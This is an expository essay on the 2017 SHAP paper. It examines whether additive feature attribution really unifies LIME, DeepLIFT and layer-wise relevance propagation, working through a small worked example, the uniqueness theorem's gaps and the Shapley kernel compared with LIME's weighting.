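# Does additive feature attribution unify LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation?

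## What did the 2017 SHAP paper claim to unify?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. A feature-attribution method takes a model f and an input x and gives each input feature (such as a word, a pixel or a patient's temperature) a score for its contribution to the prediction f(x). The score is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. The scores apply only to that prediction, and the same feature can have quite a different score for another input.

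People want such scores because the most accurate models, such as deep networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are too complicated to understand by reading them. By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to compute the scores, but it was often unclear how these were related or when to prefer one. That December, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee (2017) argued in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that six existing methods belong to a single class, and that only one way of scoring in that class has three properties they thought desirable. They called their framework SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It became popular, and van Batenburg (2025) reported in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* that the paper had over 29,000 citations.

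### Three methods built for different jobs

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built LIME to help people decide whether to trust a classifier (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). LIME treats the model as a black box, so it works with any classifier. It describes the input as a set of interpretable parts, such as the words in a document or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many copies of the input with some parts switched off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation, and LIME keeps only a handful of them so that a person can understand them. In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME explained one prediction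 by the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, so the high accuracy was not a good reason to trust the classifier.

DeepLIFT explains only neural networks. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje designed it to fix a fault in gradient-based explanations (*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, 2017). Suppose a network's output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays flat. With both inputs at 1, the gradient is zero, and switching off either input alone doesn't change the output, so both tests give each input zero importance. DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on x with its activity on a reference input, or baseline, which the user chooses to be neutral (an all-black image, for handwritten digits). It passes the difference in output back through the layers until each input feature has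 a share. The shares must add up to the whole difference, a requirement that Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta. The method takes one backward pass, so it needs less computation than switching features off one at a time.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the oldest of the three methods, came out of computer vision. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) wanted heatmaps that would show a human expert which pixels were evidence for or against the presence of an object. They treat the classifier's output, f(x), as relevance and redistribute it layer by layer to the pixels, under a conservation rule that the relevance in every layer must add up to f(x). They are explicit that this defines a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, so procedures that give different results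 can all count as LRP. One procedure in their paper obeys the conservation rule but gives every pixel the same sign, which they reject as unrealistic for many problems.

LIME only needs to query the model. DeepLIFT and LRP are propagation methods, which pass scores backwards through the network and so need access to its internals. The three designs don't obviously have much in common beyond the kind of answer they return.

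### The additive form

Lundberg and Lee treat the explanation as a model, simpler than the model f that it explains, and ask what form it takes. They start with a simplified input z′, a list of M zeros and ones marking which features are missing and which are present. A mapping hₓ converts this list into an input that f can process. For a document, hₓ might keep a word's count where the list has a 1 and set the count to zero where it has a 0. The simplified version of the input being explained, x, is x′, and hₓ(x′) = x. The mapping has the subscript x because it fills in details specific to that input.

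An additive feature attribution method, by their definition, is one whose explanation model has the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

where φᵢ is the score of feature i and φ₀ is a constant, the base value. Each present feature adds its score, whatever else is present. A local explanation should have g(z′) close to f(hₓ(z′)) when z′ is close to x′.

A function small enough to work by hand helps here. Take

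f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

which is a tiny neural network: x₁ drives the output up once it passes a threshold of 1, and x₂ holds it down. Explain its output at x = (3, 1), with the baseline (0, 0) standing in for missing features. There are four coalitions, a coalition being a set of features that are present while the others are missing. With no feature present the output is 0. With x₁ alone it is 2, with x₂ alone it is 0, and with both it is 1.

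No additive explanation reproduces all four of the model's outputs. Matching the first three requires φ₀ = 0, φ₁ = 2 and φ₂ = 0, which gives 2 for both features together, where the model gives 1. This happens because x₂ has no effect by itself but subtracts 1 when x₁ is present, and the additive form allows it only one score. The choice of attribution method determines where the resulting error falls.

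Besides LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP, Lundberg and Lee's class of additive feature attribution methods includes three methods that already used equations from cooperative game theory. Shapley regression values measure feature importance in linear models with correlated features, and require retraining the model on every subset of the features. Shapley sampling values avoid retraining by averaging over values of the missing feature taken from the training data, and save time by sampling. Quantitative input influence is a broader framework for measuring how much an input matters under a specified intervention, and it includes a sampling scheme nearly identical to Shapley sampling values.

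| Method | What a 0 in the simplified input means | Base value φ₀ that Lundberg and Lee give |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | word count set to zero, or image patch replaced by an average of its neighbours | none stated |
| DeepLIFT | feature takes its reference value | f(r), the output at the reference input r |
| LRP | feature takes the value 0 | none stated; described as like DeepLIFT |
| Shapley regression values | feature left out and model retrained | output of the model trained with no features |
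| Shapley sampling values | feature averaged over training data | same form as regression values |
| Quantitative input influence | nearly identical to sampling values | same form as regression values |

The paper's evidence that each method belongs to the class is brief, a paragraph or less for most of them. For LRP, the evidence is a remark credited to Shrikumar and colleagues that LRP equals DeepLIFT with all reference activations set to zero. The case for LIME looks strongest because LIME fits a linear function of zeros and ones, though Ribeiro and colleagues write that function without a constant term. The methods in the last three rows were already based on Shapley values. In lecture slides from 2022, Lee credits work from 2001, 2009 and 2016 with using Shapley values earlier and describes SHAP as having popularized them. The new part of the claim was that LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP belong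 in the same class.

### Three properties and one formula

Lundberg and Lee then propose three properties that the right scores φᵢ should have. In these properties, fₓ(z′) is short for f(hₓ(z′)), and z′∖i means z′ with feature i switched off.

Local accuracy requires the base value and the scores of the present features to add up to the model's output: f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢx′ᵢ. In the running example φ₀ is 0, so the two scores must sum to 1.

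Missingness requires that φᵢ = 0 whenever x′ᵢ = 0, so a feature that is missing from x gets no credit. Both features are present in the running example, so the property has no effect there. With a baseline of (0, 1), however, x₂ equals its baseline value, so it counts as missing and must score 0, and x₁ gets the full difference of 1.

Consistency compares two models, f and f′. If f′ₓ(z′) − f′ₓ(z′∖i) ≥ fₓ(z′) − fₓ(z′∖i) for every z′, then φᵢ(f′, x) ≥ φᵢ(f, x). Each side of the first inequality is a marginal contribution, the change in output when feature i joins a coalition. So if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's score must not fall. Suppose someone removes the "− 1" from the running example. The four outputs become 0, 3, 0 and 2. The marginal contributions of x₁ rise from 2 and 1 to 3 and 2, so its score must not fall.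 Those of x₂ stay at 0 and −1, so consistency, applied in both directions, requires its score to stay the same.

The scores that Lundberg and Lee single out are the Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its players. With F the set of all M features, all of them present, and S a coalition that leaves out feature i, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ fₓ(S ∪ {i}) − fₓ(S) ]

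The first bracket is a weight and the second is a marginal contribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the features arrive in random order. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's marginal contribution averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

Two features can be added in two orders. Feature x₁ contributes 2 − 0 = 2 if added first and 1 − 0 = 1 if added second, for an average of 1.5. Feature x₂ contributes 0 − 0 = 0 if added first and 1 − 2 = −1 if added second, for an average of −0.5. These averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to 1, as local accuracy requires.

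| Features present | Model output | Additive explanation with Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | −0.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The explanation is exact with nothing present and with everything present, and is half a unit too low at both coalitions in between.

Theorem 1 states that, for a given mapping hₓ, only one explanation of the additive form satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and that its scores are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee conclude that any additive feature attribution method that does not compute Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

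### What the theorem needs in order to be true

As printed, the theorem is false. The repairs are not difficult, but they change what a reader can conclude from it.

One of them concerns the base value. The conference version fixes it inside the definition of local accuracy as φ₀ = f(hₓ(0)), the model's output with every feature missing. In the first preprint of *A unified approach to interpreting model predictions*, which they posted in May 2017, Lundberg and Lee leave φ₀ open at that point. They set it separately for some of the methods, and again in a remark about the regression weights they propose, which are infinite for the empty and the full coalition and so force φ₀ to equal the output with no features. (The preprint also runs hₓ in the opposite direction, from x to x′, but nothing of substance turns on that.)

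Taken literally, the three properties in that first preprint allow an absurd explanation that gives every feature a score of zero and puts the entire prediction into φ₀. In the running example, φ₀ would be 1 and both scores would be 0. Local accuracy holds because the sum is f(x), missingness holds because every score is zero, and consistency holds because no score ever changes. Lundberg and Lee surely did not intend this, and an extra clause in the conference version rules it out. But the conference version does not apply that clause throughout. For a linear model with weights wⱼ and constant b, both versions give φ₀ = b and φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), where E[xⱼ] is the feature's average value. These add up to f(x) only if Σ wⱼE[xⱼ] is zero. The base value should be the average output, b + Σ wⱼE[xⱼ].

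A larger gap concerns symmetry, the requirement that two features get equal scores if they contribute equally to every coalition. The uniqueness result goes back to the game theorist Peyton Young, who proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule satisfying efficiency (the counterpart of local accuracy), strong monotonicity (the counterpart of consistency) and symmetry. Lundberg and Lee listed symmetry among their assumptions in an earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), but dropped it in 2017, arguing that consistency already implies it.

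Local accuracy, missingness and consistency do not guarantee that interchangeable features get equal credit. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample with two interchangeable features, where the output is 0 with neither, 1 with either alone and 3 with both. The Shapley formula gives each feature 1.5. Another rule adds the features in an order fixed in advance and credits each with the change it makes to the output, so the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. This rule also satisfies all three properties.

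Aaron Fisher makes the same point more generally in his comment *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, written after discussions with the SHAP authors. He proves that the scores from any weighting of the orders pass the printed test, provided that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. In the running example, giving weight w to the order in which x₁ comes first produces scores of 1 + w and −w. These scores pass for every w from 0 to 1, and they equal the Shapley values when w = ½.

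Fisher thinks the freedom could be useful. A doctor checking for a broken arm does a physical exam before ordering an x-ray. The exam can change the estimated probability of a break a lot if it comes first, but hardly at all if the x-ray has already shown whether the arm is broken. Averaging over both orders gives half the weight to the x-ray coming first, which almost never happens, so it can understate the exam's practical value. On this view, equal weights are a sensible default for someone with no outside knowledge, and symmetry is an assumption that needs justification.

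The formula printed in the 2017 paper is also wrong. It applies the weights for coalitions without feature i to coalitions that contain i. In the running example, this requires the factorial of −1. Fisher calls this a small typo and notes that the authors acknowledge it in an errata document. Van Batenburg also finds that when some features are missing from x, the weights must use the number of present features, not M. In his three-feature example, with one feature missing, the printed formula's scores and base value add up to 1, but the true output is 2.

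Under his corrected theorem, the Shapley values, computed over the present features, are the only scores that satisfy local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry, with the last two conditions restricted to coalitions of present features. This result is sound and close to what Lundberg and Lee wanted. But their inference about other methods is too strong, because a method in the class that departs from the Shapley values might violate only symmetry and still satisfy local accuracy and consistency.

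### Three readings of "unify"

The title promises a unified approach, and the word can bear at least three meanings that differ a good deal in strength.

On the weakest reading, the six methods can all be written in one notation. Lundberg and Lee argue for this much directly in their section on additive feature attribution methods, where they say that the six "all use the same explanation model". Nine years later, Sarpong and Commey similarly call the additive form a "common language" for LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT, LRP and integrated gradients, and say the methods differ in how they compute its coefficients. A common language is convenient, but it is a modest achievement if almost any list of scores can be put into it.

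"Unify" can also mean that the methods all estimate one quantity, some better than others. Lundberg and Lee take this view in their 2016 paper, where they describe LIME's published examples, DeepLIFT and LRP as approximations of the Shapley values of the model's expected output. Shrikumar and colleagues accept the connection for DeepLIFT, and call it a fast approximation of the Shapley values if "including" an input means moving it from its reference value to its actual one. The 2017 paper keeps the idea, presenting SHAP values as a "unified measure of feature importance that various methods approximate".

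The 2017 paper attaches conditions to this unification. SHAP values are the Shapley values obtained when fₓ(S) is the expected output of the model given the features in S. To connect DeepLIFT with them, Lundberg and Lee read its reference input as the average input and assume that the features are independent and the network is linear. In a linear model, a feature makes the same marginal contribution in every order, so the Shapley formula and DeepLIFT's rule for linear layers both return the weight times the feature's difference from the baseline. Linearity is a strong assumption because it excludes the more interesting cases, like the running example, where x₁ contributes 2 or 1 depending on which features came before it. Lundberg and Lee also state that LIME's usual settings, including the weights it gives to the altered copies, do not recover the Shapley values. More sampling would not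 help, because LIME as published optimizes a different objective.

The third meaning is that the methods belong to one class and that one member of the class is best. The paper's wording supports this reading most strongly. According to the abstract, the class "unifies six existing methods", which is notable because several recent methods in the class lack the desirable properties. That emphasis would be odd if the point were that the methods agree. The introduction also defines the class first and then applies the uniqueness result to all of it, and the conclusion of the first preprint repeats both points. Approximation comes in later, as a way to improve the older methods by moving them toward the Shapley values. So the paper does not claim that LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP are the same method or give the same scores.

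The third reading is a claim about what explanations should be like, and it is only as good as the properties behind it. The theorem also takes the mapping hₓ as given, so it doesn't settle what a missing feature means. Sarpong and Commey point out that this choice has consequences. In the example above, changing the baseline moved the attribution to x₂ from −0.5 to 0 with the same model.

In the NIPS reviews of the SHAP paper (2017), one reviewer found local accuracy too restrictive. Another recommended acceptance and praised the theory, but called the superiority of SHAP values "contentious". This reviewer gave the example of a unit in an image network that outputs zero unless the image matches some pattern well enough. If the image is white noise, the unit outputs zero, and a person would probably say that no pixel mattered. The Shapley values may still be positive for pixels that happen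 to resemble the pattern and negative for the rest.

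## Does the additive form rule anything out?

Putting six methods into one notation is informative only if some other methods don't fit it, and the additive form rules out little. Lundberg and Lee's formal definition requires only an explanation model g of that form, which anyone with one real number per feature can write down. The original model f enters only through the term "explanation model", which they define beforehand as any interpretable approximation of the original, with no limit on how poor the approximation may be.

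If the base value φ₀ is free, any set of scores can be made to add up to the model's output by setting φ₀ to f(x) minus the sum of the scores. The table shows this for the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) at x = (3, 1), where the output is 1.

| Where the scores come from | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₀ that makes the total 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −1 | −1 |
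| Occlusion (drop in output when one feature is switched off) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Two arbitrary numbers | 17 | 4 | −20 |

The last row fits the definition of additive feature attribution as well as the Shapley values do. Lundberg and Lee's argument for including DeepLIFT would apply to that row too. They take DeepLIFT's scores, choose φ₀ and observe that the result has the right form. DeepLIFT also satisfies summation-to-delta, but the definition doesn't require this.

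Lundberg and Lee come close to acknowledging how broad the class is in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), which they posted a month after the SHAP preprint. They write that the class "covers all methods that explain a model's output as a sum of real values". None of the three NIPS reviewers of the SHAP paper asked whether the definition excluded anything. One asked whether Lundberg and Lee could link the Shapley value to gradient-based methods. Gradient scores already belong to the class, so membership can't be the link this reviewer wanted.

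### Counting the freedom that is left

The three properties in the uniqueness theorem limit which additive explanations are allowed. An additive explanation of one prediction contains M + 1 free numbers. Fixing φ₀ at the model's output with every feature missing leaves M. Local accuracy fixes the sum of the scores and leaves M − 1, so for an image divided into 100 patches, 99 numbers are still free. Missingness fixes one score for each missing feature, so it fixes none when every feature is present.

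In the running example, φ₀ is 0 and the two scores must sum to 1. The Shapley values (1.5, −0.5) meet this requirement, but so do (2, −1), (100, −99) and (0.5, 0.5). The last pair gives x₂ a positive score, although x₂ never raises the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that produces this pair by giving zero to features with no effect and dividing the total equally among the others.

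Consistency compares two models, so it constrains the rule that computes the scores and can't be checked on a single list of scores. The equal-split rule violates it. In a second model that ignores x₂, the marginal contributions of x₂ are 0 and 0. These are at least as large as the 0 and −1 in the running example, where the rule gives x₂ a score of 0.5, so the score in the second model should be at least 0.5, but the rule gives 0.

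But consistency, as Lundberg and Lee state it, does not rule out (100, −99). Consider a rule that computes the Shapley values and then, whenever both features are present, adds 98.5 to the score of x₁ and subtracts 98.5 from the score of x₂. The total is unchanged, so local accuracy holds. Each feature gets the same adjustment in every model, so comparisons between models don't change, and consistency holds too. This works for any number of features, because any list with the right total equals the Shapley values plus adjustments that sum to zero. For a single prediction, then, the three properties together exclude only what local accuracy and missingness already exclude.

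Symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee had dropped as redundant, rules out the transfer rule, because that rule would give two interchangeable features scores that are 197 apart. The only scores left are then (1.5, −0.5). The additive form contributes very little to this result, which derives from Peyton Young's theorem. That theorem concerns rules that give each player in a game one number, and its proof doesn't require an explanation model g.

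### What an exact fit would require

The additive form rules something out once we compare g with the model. If the two must agree on every coalition, we get 2^M equations in M + 1 unknowns. That is 4 equations in 3 unknowns for the running example, 1,024 in 11 for ten features, and 1,048,576 in 21 for twenty.

These equations have a solution only if the features don't interact. Take two features i and j, and a coalition S that contains neither. Their interaction, given S, is

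fₓ(S ∪ {i, j}) − fₓ(S ∪ {i}) − fₓ(S ∪ {j}) + fₓ(S)

If we replace fₓ with an additive g, the terms cancel and the result is always zero. In the running example it is 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1, so no additive explanation fits. Game theorists call a game without interactions inessential. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) propose a diagnostic that gives each feature a residual alongside its Shapley value. The residuals are all zero exactly when the game is inessential.

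A model without interactions need not be linear. Removing the outer max from the running example leaves max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂). The four outputs become −1, 2, −2 and 1, and g = −1 + 3z′₁ − z′₂ matches all of them, even though the function is still nonlinear. More generally, a generalized additive model without interactions is a sum of one-variable functions of any shape. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that Shapley values recover each of these functions exactly, provided that hₓ fills in missing features without regard to the values of the present ones. In a check on one such model, the estimated Shapley values for a feature lay almost exactly on the model's own curve for that feature.

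In models like these, however, a feature makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition. It therefore gets the same score whether a method removes it from the full input, adds it to an empty one or averages its contribution over all orders. All three procedures give 3 and −1 in the modified example. Requiring an exact fit would make the additive form a strong condition, but the condition would hold only where these procedures already agree, leaving little to unify.

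### What approximate agreement would select

Lundberg and Lee want g to match the model only approximately near x′, but they leave this condition out of the definition. Adding it would limit which methods belong to the class if someone also specified how close the match must be.

Requiring strict agreement near x would select the occlusion scores, though, and the Shapley values would generally fail the requirement. The coalitions nearest to the full input are those with a single feature switched off. Together with the full input, they give M + 1 equations in M + 1 unknowns, whose only solution is the occlusion scores, with φ₀ set to whatever is left over. Here are four explanations of the running example, with the value each implies for every coalition.

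| Features present | Model | Occlusion: φ₀ = 1, scores (1, −1) | Each feature added alone: φ₀ = 0, scores (2, 0) | Shapley: φ₀ = 0, scores (1.5, −0.5) | φ₀ = 0, scores (100, −99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 100 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −99 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Because the interaction is −1, the absolute errors in any column must add up to at least 1. Occlusion, adding each feature alone, and the Shapley values all reach this minimum, but their errors fall on different coalitions. Occlusion's error is all on the empty coalition, the error from adding each feature alone is all on the full input, and the Shapley values split theirs between the two single-feature coalitions. The scores (100, −99) have a total error of 197, so almost any requirement of fit across the coalitions would exclude them.

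Lundberg and Lee, who proposed the original definition, later included a similar condition in a related one. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) deals with global importance, or how much each feature adds to a model's predictive power over a whole dataset. It defines a class of methods in which the scores for the features in a set, plus a constant, approximate that set's predictive power. It then sorts the methods by which sets they approximate well. Ablation studies, which retrain the model without one feature at a time, do well when at most one feature is excluded. Methods that test each feature by itself do well when at most one is included. The paper's own method uses Shapley values and fits all the sets at once by weighted least squares.

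This is more informative than the 2017 definition, because placing a method in the class involves saying which coalitions its scores describe. The class still has no sharp boundary, since Covert and colleagues set no tolerance, choose the constant separately to suit each group of methods, and accept that even "a crude approximation may provide users with some insight".

### Where the interactions go

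An additive explanation of a model with interactions must fold them into the scores of single features. Bordt and von Luxburg work out how the Shapley values do this. They divide the model's output at x into a part for each group of features, where a group's part is whatever its smaller subgroups don't already account for. In the running example, x₁ has a part of 2, x₂ has 0, and the pair has −1. Writing fᵢ, fᵢⱼ and so on for these parts, the Shapley value is

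φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

Each interaction is thus split equally among the features involved, so x₁ gets 2 − ½ = 1.5 and x₂ gets 0 − ½ = −0.5.

An explanation that lists the pair separately, as (2, 0, −1), reproduces all four outputs. The additive form excludes this explanation, along with rules, examples and anything else that isn't one score per feature. Lundberg and Lee were aware of this restriction, and their conclusion lists interaction effects and new classes of explanation model as promising next steps. The restriction also makes explanations shorter and easier to read. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) gives the number of terms as n(n + 1)/2 when only single features and pairs matter, so twenty features would need 210 scores instead of 20.

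The drawback is that different models can get the same attributions. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), for independent features that each have a mean of zero. Every feature gets a Shapley value of 1 in both models. In the second model, however, a small increase in x₂ changes the output twice as much as the same increase in x₁.

Their other, more worrying example is an imaginary admissions model that computes g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. It admits applicants whose result is above zero, which happens only when g and d have opposite signs. An applicant with g = d = 1 gets a result of 0 and is rejected, but a man applying to the same department would be admitted. Yet the Shapley values of gender and department are both 0 for the rejected applicant, because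 each feature's individual effect cancels against its share of the interaction. Someone checking this decision for discrimination could not tell from the scores that gender affected it.

How much this matters depends on how strongly features interact in real models. Bordt and von Luxburg measured interaction as the average number of features per group in their decomposition, giving more weight to groups with larger parts, so a value of 1 means no interaction. They compared four kinds of classifier on four datasets and found that the degree of interaction varied widely. On the more complex datasets, some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the additive one. But more interaction did not reliably mean more accuracy, since the nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high degree of interaction and tended to be less accurate than the additive model. These datasets had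 few enough features to evaluate every coalition, so the results are weak evidence about the text and image models that LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP were built to explain.

### Candidates and a way to choose among them

A defender of the 2017 paper can accept all this and reply that "linear model" is a broad term too. Any list of coefficients defines a linear model, even a list of random numbers, but statisticians don't find the term empty. It defines a set of candidates, and statisticians choose among them using a criterion such as least squares. Similarly, the additive form defines the set of candidate explanations, and consistency (with some help from symmetry) determines which one to use.

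I think this is the right way to read the definition, and Lundberg and Lee's earlier work supports it. Their 2016 paper introduces the additive form as an assumption in a fitting problem, which is to find the g that minimizes a weighted error against the model plus a penalty for complexity. Under that assumption, their axioms lead to a particular choice of weights, error and penalty. The additive form limits the search for g there, as it does in ordinary regression.

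Lundberg and Lee's work on decision trees shows why the choice of scores matters. The XGBoost package explained a prediction by following the input's path through each tree and crediting each feature with the change in output at its splits. Lundberg and Lee note that these path scores have every desired property except consistency. They compare two small trees that use fever and cough. Cough has more influence in the second tree, yet its path score is lower there. This happens because the path method in effect adds features in the order the tree tests them, which can differ between models. Both sets of scores are additive, so checking for the additive form could not have revealed the inconsistency.

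They also tested whether the difference mattered in data from 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study. Grouping people by their SHAP values explained more of the variation in a cognitive score than grouping them by path scores did. The comparison uses one dataset and includes none of the three methods, but it gives some reason to care which additive method one uses.

The defence works for the claim that Shapley values are the best of the class, given the properties, but not for the claim that LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP were unified. Similarly, least squares doesn't unify all the other ways of picking coefficients for a linear model. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless find "the formal sense in which SHAP unifies" these methods in the uniqueness theorem, arguing that the properties force any method with an additive g to coincide with the Shapley values. This is true only of methods that have the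 properties, and Lundberg and Lee complained that LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP lack at least one of them. The theorem implies only that such methods don't produce the Shapley values, and it implies the same about a list of random numbers.

Which rule is "best" also depends on the chosen properties. *ESENSC* (2026) proposes another axiomatic rule, which agrees with the Shapley values when only pairs of features interact but can differ from them when larger groups interact. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which a feature has a SHAP score of 0 even though it is relevant to the prediction by the paper's formal definition. Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider a model that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and average zero, every feature gets the same Shapley value regardless of its size, which is the same equal split that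 seemed uninformative for additive models.

The additive form also means more for LIME than for DeepLIFT and LRP. LIME fits g to the model's outputs, so a user can check the predictions its scores give for coalitions. DeepLIFT and LRP never fit a g, and Lundberg and Lee constructed one afterwards from the two methods' scores.

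## Why does LIME's weighting miss the Shapley values, and which properties does it break?

LIME computes its scores by regression, so they depend on the model, which coalitions enter the regression, and how much weight each one gets. One particular set of weights makes the regression return the Shapley values. LIME uses different weights, so its scores generally break local accuracy. With some of its default settings, they also break consistency.

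### What LIME computes

LIME first perturbs the input. Ribeiro and colleagues choose at random how many of its parts to keep, then which ones, and repeat this to get many altered copies. For images, the LIME package instead keeps each patch independently with probability one half. It makes 1,000 copies by default, the first of which is the unaltered image.

Tables of numbers need an extra step because a feature such as age has no obvious "off" state. By default, the package divides each column into four bins that hold equal shares of the data. For every copy, it picks a random bin in each column and draws a value from it. A feature counts as present if its value lands in the same bin as the original, which happens about a quarter of the time.

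LIME then runs the model on every copy. For a classifier, the output is the probability of one class, and each class gets its own explanation.

The third step is to weight the copies by their similarity to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use an exponential kernel, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is the width. The LIME package uses 2σ² in the denominator and measures distance between the lists of zeros and ones. If s of the M features are present, the cosine distance from the full list is 1 − √(s/M), and the Euclidean distance is √(M − s). The weights can be calculated from the default distances and widths in the package's documentation.

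| Input | Distance | Default width σ | Weight with half the features missing | Weight with all features missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | cosine | 25 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| Images | cosine | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| Tables | Euclidean | 0.75 × √M | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The widths for text and images look very different but describe the same curve, because the text code multiplies the distance by 100 first.

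In the last step LIME fits the additive explanation g. It looks for the scores that minimize

Σ π(z′) [f(hₓ(z′)) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the copies, π is the kernel weight and Ω is a penalty on complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K features. They choose these with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fit the chosen ones by weighted least squares. The package uses ridge regression instead, which adds the sum of the squared scores to the error. It also keeps at most ten features by default for text and tables, and it fits the constant φ₀ that the formula in the paper lacks.

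Along with the scores, the LIME package returns g's prediction for the original input. In verbose mode, it prints this prediction next to the model's output. The two would always be equal if LIME had local accuracy.

### The weights that give Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee asked which choices of error, weights and penalty would make this regression return the Shapley values. Their answer, the paper's second theorem, keeps the squared error, drops the penalty, and gives each coalition of size s the weight

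π(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. They call this the Shapley kernel. For ten features, it compares with LIME's defaults as follows (only the ratios within a column matter).

| Features present, out of ten | Shapley kernel | LIME for images | LIME for tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
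| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.0003 | 0.41 |

LIME gives a coalition less weight the more features it lacks. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so with ten features in total, a coalition of one gets the same weight as a coalition of nine, and each mid-sized coalition gets very little.

At s = 0 and s = M the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. Any error at those two coalitions would make the total error infinite, so the regression has to match the model there exactly. This sets φ₀ to the output with every feature missing and makes φ₀ plus all the scores equal f(x), which is local accuracy. A program can avoid the infinite weights by using these two equations to eliminate two of the unknowns and then running an ordinary regression on the rest.

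The regression must still divide the total among the features. Moving a little credit from feature j to feature i changes g only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two. These coalitions form pairs, T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}, where T contains neither feature. Because g is additive, its values for the two members of any pair differ by φᵢ − φⱼ. The best fit therefore sets φᵢ − φⱼ equal to a weighted average of the model's differences, fₓ(T ∪ {i}) − fₓ(T ∪ {j}), with weights proportional to the kernel.

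Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i also gives a weighted average of these differences, in which a set T of size t has the weight t!(M − t − 2)!/(M − 1)!. With s = t + 1, this weight is the Shapley kernel multiplied by M/(M − 1). The regression and the Shapley formula therefore give the same difference between any two scores. They also give the same total, so every score is the same.

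In the running example, the model gives 2 with x₁ alone and 0 with x₂ alone. The only possible T is the empty set, so φ₁ − φ₂ = 2 − 0 = 2. The scores must sum to 1, so φ₁ = 1.5 and φ₂ = −0.5.

Game theorists had found this regression long before. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) credits it to Charnes and colleagues. In 1988 they looked for the best additive approximation of a game, requiring the approximation's scores to add up to the correct total. One choice of weights gave the Shapley value, and other choices gave a family they called weighted Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge the 1988 result in a footnote and say they found it while preparing their paper. They added the connection to LIME, and with it a practical way to estimate Shapley values for any model, which they named Kernel SHAP.

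### Local accuracy

A kernel that halves the weight for every missing feature is easy to work with by hand. In the running example, it gives a weight of 1 to the full input, 1/2 to each single feature and 1/4 to the empty coalition. Least squares then gives φ₀ = 4/9 and scores of 4/3 and −2/3.

| Features present | Weight | Model | Explanation g | Error of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 0 | 4/9 | +4/9 |
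| x₁ | 1/2 | 2 | 16/9 | −2/9 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 0 | −2/9 | −2/9 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 10/9 | +1/9 |

The explanation gives 10/9 for the full input, where the model gives 1, so local accuracy fails.

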